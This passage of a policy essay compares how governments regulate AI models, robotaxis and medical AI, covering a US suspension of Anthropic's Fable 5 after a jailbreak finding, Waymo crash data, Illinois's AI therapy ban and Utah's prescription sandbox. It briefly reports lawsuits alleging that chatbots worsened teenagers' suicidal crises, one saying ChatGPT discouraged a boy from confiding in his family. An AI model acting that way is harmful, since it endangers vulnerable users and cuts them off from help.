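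The clearest claim of business disruption comes from a lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion sued the government after those developers lost access. Its complaint described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026). That is hard to accept at face value, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and Legion could still use the models it had relied on the week before. Legion argues more convincingly that ground lost to competitors is hard to regain, but the order took Fable 5 from them too.

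The suspension left Anthropic less time to sell Fable 5. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's 2025 plan for AI, argued in a late-June essay that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window", he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5's window was especially short because Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 45 days after Fable 5's launch. Opus 5 scored 79.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, almost level with Fable 5. The suspension took up 19 of those 45 days, but Anthropic lost less revenue than this suggests because many customers kept paying it for Opus 4.8.

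Other costs could last longer. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors now had to consider the risk of another shutdown (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, Ball said the order had confirmed a fear he had heard from foreign partners, that Americans would turn the models off when they got angry. If customers abroad switch suppliers as a result, the loss will appear over years, so comparing the 19 days with the weeks around them cannot measure it.

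### Improvised licensing

Critics mainly objected that officials had created a licensing system without admitting it or writing any rules. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, says the directive imposed the same compulsory preclearance that the 2 June order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary scheme.

Ball (2026), in *Leviathan Waking*, compared the situation to a country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator. A company there releases a valuable medicine without using the government's voluntary safety review. A side effect puts a few patients in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. The company cannot tell whether officials want it to fix that side effect, fix all side effects, or apologize. Ball argued that a government with no standards can swing within weeks from allowing almost everything to tolerating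 almost no risk.

By late June Ball was making a broader criticism, which Mowshowitz summarises. Ball accepted that the security problems were real, but argued that the White House did not know what its rules would be and would refuse by default until it had some. He wrote that the officials setting the standard did not understand the technology and that those who did had been pushed aside. CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the episode. Ball also argued that society can learn to manage powerful models only by releasing them widely, at first with overly cautious safeguards, and that reserving them for approved institutions is incompatible with a democratic republic. He was moving to OpenAI, whose model the government was also holding back, so he had an interest in the outcome.

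In the second half of the essay, Ball proposed regulating the companies instead of approving each model. State laws and the developers' own safety policies would be the starting point. Private auditors would check whether companies followed them, the government would supervise the auditors, and security agencies would run their own tests. Mowshowitz thought this was a reasonable minimum, but he disagreed with Ball about access because he considers some limits on the most advanced models inevitable and necessary. He also expected the White House to release the delayed models before long, which it did within weeks.

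The government's defenders could argue that the threat was fast-moving and the order easy to reverse. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of product with civilian and military uses that they exist to govern. Officials who hear that a widely available model may help hackers cannot know at first whether the finding is trivial. If they wait for certainty and the finding is serious, attacks may come before they act. Fable 5 ran only on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so Commerce could undo the order, and it did so once Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak.

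This justifies a brief pause for Fable 5 better than it justifies the rest of the order. Mythos 5 was already limited to vetted organisations and had fewer safeguards to bypass, so withdrawing it took a tool from defenders without fixing the weakness Amazon had found. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring foreign employees could have sidelined some of the researchers needed to repair Fable 5's filters. He also said the letter set no standard, and Anthropic said it gave no specifics about the danger.

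Anthropic does not oppose government control in principle. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors judge unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism. Some opponents of licensing suspected that the episode would help his proposal succeed. The article *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* predicts that Anthropic will offer formal licensing as the sensible replacement for export controls. The article itself favours a law with clear standards and open procedures, and Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the rules.

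A law would not necessarily keep politics out of the decisions. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided at the end of June, the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Congress could still create a commission to license frontier models, but it could not stop a president from dismissing commissioners over their rulings. Ball thinks private auditors would partly solve this, because elected officials would set the safety standard and technical bodies would judge whether a model met it. But the auditors would still answer to officials the president can dismiss.

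## Robotaxis and the cities that keep them out

When a city keeps out robotaxis, which are taxis that drive themselves, its residents still rely on human drivers. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so the benefits the city gives up may include saved lives. By contrast, most programmers who lost Fable 5 could switch to a model almost as good.

### Waiting for a nearly perfect car

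*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND study, compares letting people buy self-driving cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The documentation for the study's model, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), lists what a user has to assume: how much people will drive, how much safer ordinary cars will become, how fast self-driving cars will spread and improve, whether they will make people travel more, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model only calculates the deaths that follow from these assumptions.

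Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations, and in none of them did waiting save lives in the long run. At best the two policies led to similar numbers of deaths, and at worst waiting cost more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out one pair of scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
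| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of US miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

From 2040 the cars are about equally safe in both scenarios, so much of the gap comes from how many are on the road. Cars introduced later spread faster, but not fast enough to make up for a 20-year head start.

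The delay is that long because the cars in the model improve mainly by driving, so keeping them off the road slows their improvement. Kalra and Groves found that waiting would do little harm if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. The case for early release also requires that the first cars are 10% safer, which nobody had an accepted way to check in 2017, and that the public tolerates the crashes that remain. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right safety threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a robotics start-up and had worked on Google's driverless cars, and said that this had not influenced the study.

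Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, but companies ran small fleets of taxis in selected cities. The largest of them, Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, achieved much of the improvement that RAND had expected to require widespread use. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study which found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than a human benchmark over 7.1 million driverless miles. A city considering Waymo today therefore no longer has to choose between allowing a mediocre car now and waiting for a good one.

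### Waymo's record

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo (2026) calculated that they had 47 fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 94%. Three months later, Waymo's public data page showed 271.3 million miles and 55 fewer of these crashes, a reduction of 95%. It also showed 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

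The June figures imply that Waymo's cars were in three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but luck cannot explain a gap this wide. Even if Waymo's cars would normally have had nine such crashes, the reduction would still be about 85%.

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, which excludes freeways. Because dense districts have more crashes, it weights each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human-driven group, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver usually involves only one Waymo.

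Drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its benchmark for human drivers to account for them. It doesn't adjust the benchmark for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are. The data on Waymo's own crashes comes from reports that federal rules require regardless of fault. A crash counts as serious only if the police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury. If Waymo doesn't have the police report by publication, it lists the severity as unknown, so the latest total could be missing a serious crash.

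Much of the published research comes from Waymo, so suspicion is reasonable. But its researchers have published peer-reviewed articles that open their method to outside criticism and break the results down by type of crash. One article covering 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections (Harvey, 2025, *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*).

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Its staff reviewed companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of this kind than human drivers and 81% fewer that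 caused an injury. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. The results for all crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most, so they might be safer whoever drove them. Insurance claims help address this problem. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. They still had 90% fewer when compared with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

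Empty cars are harder to adjust for. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a robotaxi with nobody inside, and a crash is less likely to hurt someone when one vehicle is empty. By Jang's estimate, this explains about 42% of the difference in injury rates between driverless and human crashes. Empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's advantage, because crashes that set off an airbag have also fallen by 82%, and a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

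### What the record leaves open

Waymo has not driven far enough to show whether its cars prevent deaths. Americans have a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, ordinary driving over Waymo's 271 million miles would involve only about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion.

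The record also comes from a limited set of places. Critics cited by Quartz have noted that Waymo's cars drive on city streets the company has mapped in advance. The data page leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them, and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. The benchmark cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Other companies' cars may be better or worse than Waymo's. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Jang instead compared the types of crash that driverless and human-driven vehicles have. Single-vehicle crashes and collisions while turning across another vehicle's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones. This is consistent with Waymo's results, but it doesn't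 measure how often any company's cars crash, and 79% of the driverless crashes were Waymo's. Jang also used a language model to sort the crashes, and it agreed with the official coding only 74% of the time.

### How many crashes would a city avoid?

Waymo avoided 55 serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, or about 0.2 per million, which is almost the same rate as in the March figures. At that rate, a service driving 100 million miles a year in another city would avoid about 20 serious crashes a year. The rate may be different there, because it depends on how dangerous the streets already are. Human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, and 0.10 in Phoenix.

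The estimate also assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces one driven by an average motorist, but in New York it would often replace one driven by a professional. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College, led by the former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, tried to compare Waymo with professional drivers. They worked with Open Plans, a group that campaigns for more liveable streets. They announced that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire vehicles, as Nessen (2026) reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* Waymo's rate was based on three crashes. In one of them, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a Tesla driver going 98 miles per hour hit a line of stopped cars, one of which then bumped a Waymo.

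The team retracted the finding after Waymo pointed out errors. The team's revised report found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles and 87% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). If Waymo has about 0.011 serious crashes per million miles, then New York's for-hire drivers have about 0.085, well below the 0.21 for average drivers in Waymo's cities.

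Empty driving lowers the estimate further. The Hunter team calculated that Waymo's cars in California travel 0.71 miles empty for each mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for services such as Uber and Lyft in New York (Streetsblog NYC, 2026). At that rate, only about 58 million of every 100 million robotaxi miles carry a passenger. Private cars would need about that many miles for the same trips, and services such as Uber and Lyft would need 87 million.

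| What 100 million robotaxi miles replace | Human miles replaced (millions) | Serious crashes with human drivers | Serious crashes with robotaxis | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same distance by average drivers | 100 | 21 | 1 | 20 |
| Trips in private cars | 58 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Trips with New York for-hire drivers | 87 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

The last row is the least certain, because it combines two studies that may define a serious crash differently. But robotaxis do better in all three rows. Robotaxis would make the streets slightly more dangerous only if most of their passengers would otherwise have walked, taken the subway or stayed at home.

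### New York lets the permits lapse

In August 2025 New York City allowed Waymo to test eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn. The cars carried no passengers, and an operator sat behind the wheel, as state law requires. Nobody reported a crash. The following January, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalising commercial robotaxi pilots in the state outside the city, but withdrew the plan a month later. The city's permit ran until 31 March 2026, according to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*, and the state's testing permit expired at about the same time.

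It is not entirely clear who made the decision. The Transport Workers Union, which had called for an end to the tests, praised Mayor Zohran Mamdani for denying Waymo permission. Gizmodo's *Waymo Has Stopped Testing Its Robotaxis in New York City* described him as non-committal. Waymo hoped the state budget would renew its state permit, according to West Side Spirit's *Waymo's Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire*.

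Ending the pilot did almost no direct harm to New Yorkers, since the eight cars carried no passengers and state law keeps the taxi service out. But it removed the most direct way to learn how Waymo's software performs in New York traffic. Waymo can still collect data with human-driven cars, but this gives much less information about how the software would behave.

The permit rules do not match risk very well either. In September, Khalifeh (2026) reported in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* that Tesla was testing its Cybercabs in Manhattan and Brooklyn with a person in the driver's seat. Waymo's test cars had also had a person in the driver's seat, but the city classed Tesla's system as "supervised" rather than autonomous, so Tesla needed no permit.

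### Safety and jobs

Some of the opposition is more about jobs than crashes. State senator Luis Sepulveda has proposed a law requiring a human driver in every for-hire vehicle. He told the libertarian magazine Reason that he could not support something that would put more than 100,000 people out of work almost overnight. Bhairavi Desai, president of the Taxi Workers Alliance, called robotaxis an existential threat to the job. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the company's exclusion to local politicians, unions and the taxi lobby. Waymo has also lobbied, spending $1.1 million in the state in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*).

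Better evidence that robotaxis are safe can ease concerns about safety, but it adds to concerns about jobs, because a robotaxi that drives well is more likely to replace human drivers. Sepulveda raises both concerns. On safety, he doubts that human drivers are worse than machines, and he has pointed out that a Waymo struck a child in California.

Drivers' lost income should be counted as a cost of deployment, although passengers and robotaxi companies would gain part of what drivers lost. The loss would probably be gradual, since Waymo reportedly had fewer than 4,000 cars nationwide in July, while New York City has nearly 120,000 for-hire vehicles. Sepulveda also said that Waymo should pay for the disruption. A charge on each ride to compensate drivers would do that and keep the safety benefit, which his bill would give up to protect the jobs.

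### The best case against robotaxis

New York has public transport, which is safer than cars of any kind. According to an opinion article in Streetsblog NYC (2026), even if robotaxis cut deaths by 90%, they would still have about 65 deaths per 100 billion passenger miles, compared with 30 for public transport. Riders who switched from the subway to robotaxis would therefore be somewhat less safe. The switch would also add traffic. Based on the Hunter team's figures for empty miles, robotaxis would drive about 15% further than for-hire cars to serve the same passengers, and scarce parking could increase the difference.

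The extra driving would not cancel the safety gain for people who switch from taxis. With 62% fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis could drive more than twice as far as for-hire cars and still have fewer injury crashes. Congestion is also a harm, though, and crash statistics do not measure it. They also do not fully measure the other problems that the TWU lists, such as robotaxis blocking emergency crews and stopping during a power cut in San Francisco. A fault that affects all of Waymo's cars could block streets across a city, whereas a human driver's mistake usually involves one car.

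Schwartz took about a dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco, felt completely safe and expects the cars will eventually be clearly safer than professional drivers. But he doubts that if ten competing companies followed Waymo, they would all obey speed limits as carefully, and he remembers Uber flooding New York with cars and devastating the yellow-cab trade. This is a good reason for caution about scale, because a city would find it much harder to remove thousands of cars with regular customers than to end a pilot of eight cars.

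Most of these objections support a conditional licence better than a ban. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* recommends that companies publish their data and compare their safety with that of professional drivers before they get a licence. It also suggests charging fees, limiting robotaxis in dense areas with good public transport, and controlling how many operate. A state could impose all of these conditions and still admit a company with a good record.

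### Cruise

California suspended the driverless service of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in October 2023, after one of its robotaxis ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco who had been hit by a human driver. The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet before stopping, according to *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*. The state said Cruise had lied about footage of the crash, according to a report in The Drive that *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites.

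The suspension followed an injury and a specific failure, so it was not precautionary. The car had kept moving with a person underneath it. The accusation of lying may have mattered even more, because regulators get most of their information about driverless crashes from the operators and cannot supervise a company whose reports they do not believe.

Nobody knows whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers overall. The IIHS researchers counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough for a person to report, compared with 89 for Waymo, but they had no mileage for Cruise. The suspension might have removed cars that were safer than the average driver. Even so, the lost benefit was probably small. The backlash that Kalra had feared in 2017 stopped only Cruise, and Waymo stayed on the road in San Francisco, where it could take many of the same passengers.

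California could do this because it licensed each company separately. New York requires every company to use a human operator, so Waymo cannot earn an exemption with a better record.

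## AI in health care: a ban in Illinois and supervised trials in Utah

No safety record would earn a company with an excellent AI therapist permission to operate in Illinois, and Waymo is in much the same position in New York. Utah, by contrast, lets selected health companies do things that its laws normally forbid, on a small scale and under supervision, in exchange for data on the results.

### What Illinois forbids

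The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law on 1 August 2025. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

The Act also bars licensed therapists from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions on its own, or detect emotions. AI may help with scheduling, billing and notes, and may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. If the AI works from a recording or transcript of a session, the client must first consent in writing. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

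Mario Treto, the head of the state's licensing department, defended the law by pointing to programs whose responses "harm patients", according to Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*. The state's announcement mentioned a chatbot that had advised a fictional former addict to take methamphetamine. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) reported that another stated aim was to protect therapists' jobs. As with robotaxis, evidence that AI therapy works might increase concern about jobs.

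The Act clearly applies to a company that sells an AI therapist, but it is much less clear whether it applies to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which many people use for emotional support but OpenAI does not sell as therapy. The law may therefore remove products designed for treatment while leaving general chatbots available. Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health app Ash, made this complaint to Illinois users when it blocked their access, according to news reports in September 2025.

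### What a therapy ban may forgo

The best evidence on the possible benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for treatment. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group for all three conditions. Users also trusted the chatbot about as much as people trust a human professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

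Therabot's effect on depression symptoms was smaller than the most widely circulated figure, a 51% fall, which Landes repeated in *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study*. People on the waiting list also improved. After eight weeks, depressed users' scores on a 27-point questionnaire had fallen by about 7.9 points, compared with 4.2 points on the waiting list. The 3.7-point difference, a little under half of the total fall, is the better estimate of the benefit.

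Even that estimate applies only to people who would otherwise be waiting for treatment. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, so it cannot show what people who already have a therapist would gain. Therabot was a research system that Illinois residents could not buy in 2025, so the ban did not immediately deprive them of it. The larger loss may come later, because the Act gives developers no way to win approval by running a good trial.

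### Harm from general chatbots

The best-known cases of harm involve products not sold as therapy. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. These claims are allegations, and a few cases cannot show how often chatbots make a crisis worse. But many people use chatbots during a crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them.

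The Therabot trial provides little evidence about these dangers. Heinz and colleagues warned that companion chatbots can be very engaging but that nobody trains or evaluates them to treat clinical-level symptoms, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The trial enrolled only adults, and staff monitored the conversations and could intervene. It was also too small to detect rare harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 106 users would have about a 90% chance of including no such case.

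A death involving a general chatbot is weak evidence against a supervised tool like Therabot, and the Illinois law restricts supervised tools more than general chatbots.

It is unclear what Illinois residents did once the ban took effect. If they turned to therapists, the law worked as its sponsors hoped, but it may have done harm if they used general chatbots instead or went without help. A difference-in-differences study could compare therapy appointments, chatbot use and emergency visits in Illinois and neighbouring states before and after August 2025. The chatbot companies hold much of the data such a study would need.

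### How Utah's sandbox works

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a named product in return for data and safeguards. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates a separate agreement with each company. According to the National Law Review, one of the first agreements was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health app that schools can offer to teenagers.

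The agreement that attracted the most attention lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with an option to extend it once, and announced it in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure and depression. It excludes controlled substances, and the AI may not start a new treatment or change a dose.

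A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. Each renewal costs $4 in the early phase, according to IT Brief UK.

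Normally only licensed people may authorise prescriptions. Utah agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic's AI, or to discipline doctors for being listed as the prescriber on renewals the AI handled. It also relaxed some telehealth rules. Privacy law still applies, and injured patients can still sue.

Human review decreases over three phases. A doctor reviews each of the first 250 patients' renewals before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. After that, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a Fierce Healthcare article, reports that the company's leaders described the second phase as a review of only 10% of cases, though the agreement requires a review of every case.

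Doctronic must send the state a monthly report on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. The report also includes a random sample of anonymised cases. Doctronic must disclose any adverse health outcome it learns of, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, when doctors were still approving every renewal. The approximate figures below are based on Fierce Healthcare's percentages.

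| Outcome | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor wanted more information | 6 |
| AI declined to renew, and the doctor agreed | 19 |
| AI declined to renew, and the doctor thought it too cautious | 9 |

A second doctor reviewed the cases in the second row and usually agreed with the AI. In about two cases in 100, the AI recommended renewal and neither doctor did. In these results, the AI was more often too cautious than too permissive.

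Doctors in the pilot agreed at first review with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's system recommended. According to Fortune (2026), the company had said its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time, but that figure came from its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which compared treatment plans and did not test prescription renewals.

These doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so if the AI failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the doctor might have missed it too. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the Medical Licensing Board, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

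About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had also given the state its own analyses of cases in which the AI and the doctors disagreed, and none of these cases ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale. This evidence is encouraging but limited. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%. And because a doctor approved every renewal, a clean record would mostly be evidence that the AI is safe when working with a doctor, though later phases will test it with less help.

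The state also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits, and had scheduled most measurements of them for later. The results will be hard to interpret, because patients choose whether to use Doctronic and there is no randomly assigned control group. If its users take their medicines more regularly than other people, that may be because more organised people choose to use it.

### A dispute over medical records

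In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state made it, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, later urged the board to press for stronger safeguards.

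Critics pointed out that the AI usually sees only a list of dispensed drugs. A full medical record might show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered requiring access to the full record, with a free video appointment for patients whose records Doctronic could not obtain. The memo conceded that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, the kind of care the pilot provides.

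But 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary-care provider, and the Office feared that a strict rule would exclude the people most likely to benefit. It also argued that conventional renewals often involve little review and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without consulting the prescriber. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a doctor, and note the reasons of those who refuse.

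The memo proposed stricter measures for particular drugs, including removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring extra questions, laboratory results and doctor's visits for patients taking certain blood thinners. This is more precise than suspending the pilot because it adds protection where an error would be most dangerous without changing other renewals.

The Office also found that Doctronic's terms of service claimed the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic had publicly promoted its malpractice insurance for the AI. The memo proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. Liability matters more in a sandbox because the state has suspended some of the rules that would otherwise discourage carelessness.

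### How much are easier renewals worth?

Supporters of the pilot cite an estimate that 125,000 US deaths a year are linked to people not taking medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its share of the deaths linked to that friction would be roughly 375 a year.

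The AI could prevent only a fraction of these. Pavelle's 30% includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and a cheap renewal doesn't lower the price of the drug. The 125,000 figure is also based on a correlation, and people who skip their pills often have other problems that shorten their lives. Many patients have good alternatives, such as their own doctor, a pharmacist's emergency refill or a $39 video visit from Doctronic. The pilot could still be worthwhile, because someone who has no doctor and has run out of pills may lose a lot without it.

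### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah expanded the programme before it had evidence of benefits from Doctronic. It authorised Nolla Health to use AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne creams and gels. A doctor approves each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will prescribe by itself and a doctor will review its decisions daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Mild acne is a sensible place to start because a mistake with a skin cream is unlikely to do lasting harm. The state has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

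A state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla app might count as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). These companies therefore depend on federal regulators continuing to hold off, which could change with a new policy or after a serious injury.

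### Breast screening in Sweden

Medical AI can also gain permission through large randomised trials. The strongest example is Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI helped radiologists spot suspicious areas and determined whether one or two of them read each scan, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

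Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, according to HealthDay (2026). That is about 82 women against 93, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and they did. It also caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, without more false alarms. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, epocrates reports.

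Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less screen-reading work and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If a country that screens a million women a year with two readers per scan banned the software, it would forgo a saving of about 880,000 readings a year. It might also have about 210 more interval cancers, though the plausible range is from 280 fewer to 700 more. The labour saving is much more certain than the medical benefit. Nobody yet knows whether the additional detections save lives, and some of those cancers might never have caused illness.

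In the United States one radiologist usually reads each scan, so AI would save less labour there. A radiologist read every scan in the Swedish trial, so its results do not apply to AI that works alone, which is how Utah eventually wants Doctronic's AI to work.

### Clearing updates in advance

The Swedish trial tested software from 2021, and developers keep improving such programs. In the United States, a significant change to an approved medical device normally requires another application to the FDA, which aims to decide ordinary clearance applications within 90 days of review time. A company that made four such changes could therefore spend about a year in review while hospitals used older versions. Patients would wait for better software, much as Americans in the 1970s waited for drugs already sold in Britain.

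In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one, sets the results the new version must achieve, and assesses the risks. For example, a maker of breast-screening software might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. If the retrained version finds at least as many cancers as the old one in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms, the company can release it without another application; otherwise it must keep the old version in use.

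The saving is largest for products that change often in predictable ways. A plan cannot cover a change that substantially alters the device's purpose, such as turning software that assists radiologists into software that replaces them. The maker usually runs the tests itself, and those tests can miss a problem nobody foresaw when the FDA approved the plan, so hospitals still need to watch how each new version performs on their own patients.

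## The EU AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act sets common rules for whole categories of use in 27 countries, whereas Utah negotiates with one company at a time and the FDA clears one device at a time. The Act's strictest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. Many of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them by 16 months.

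### How the Act sorts AI systems

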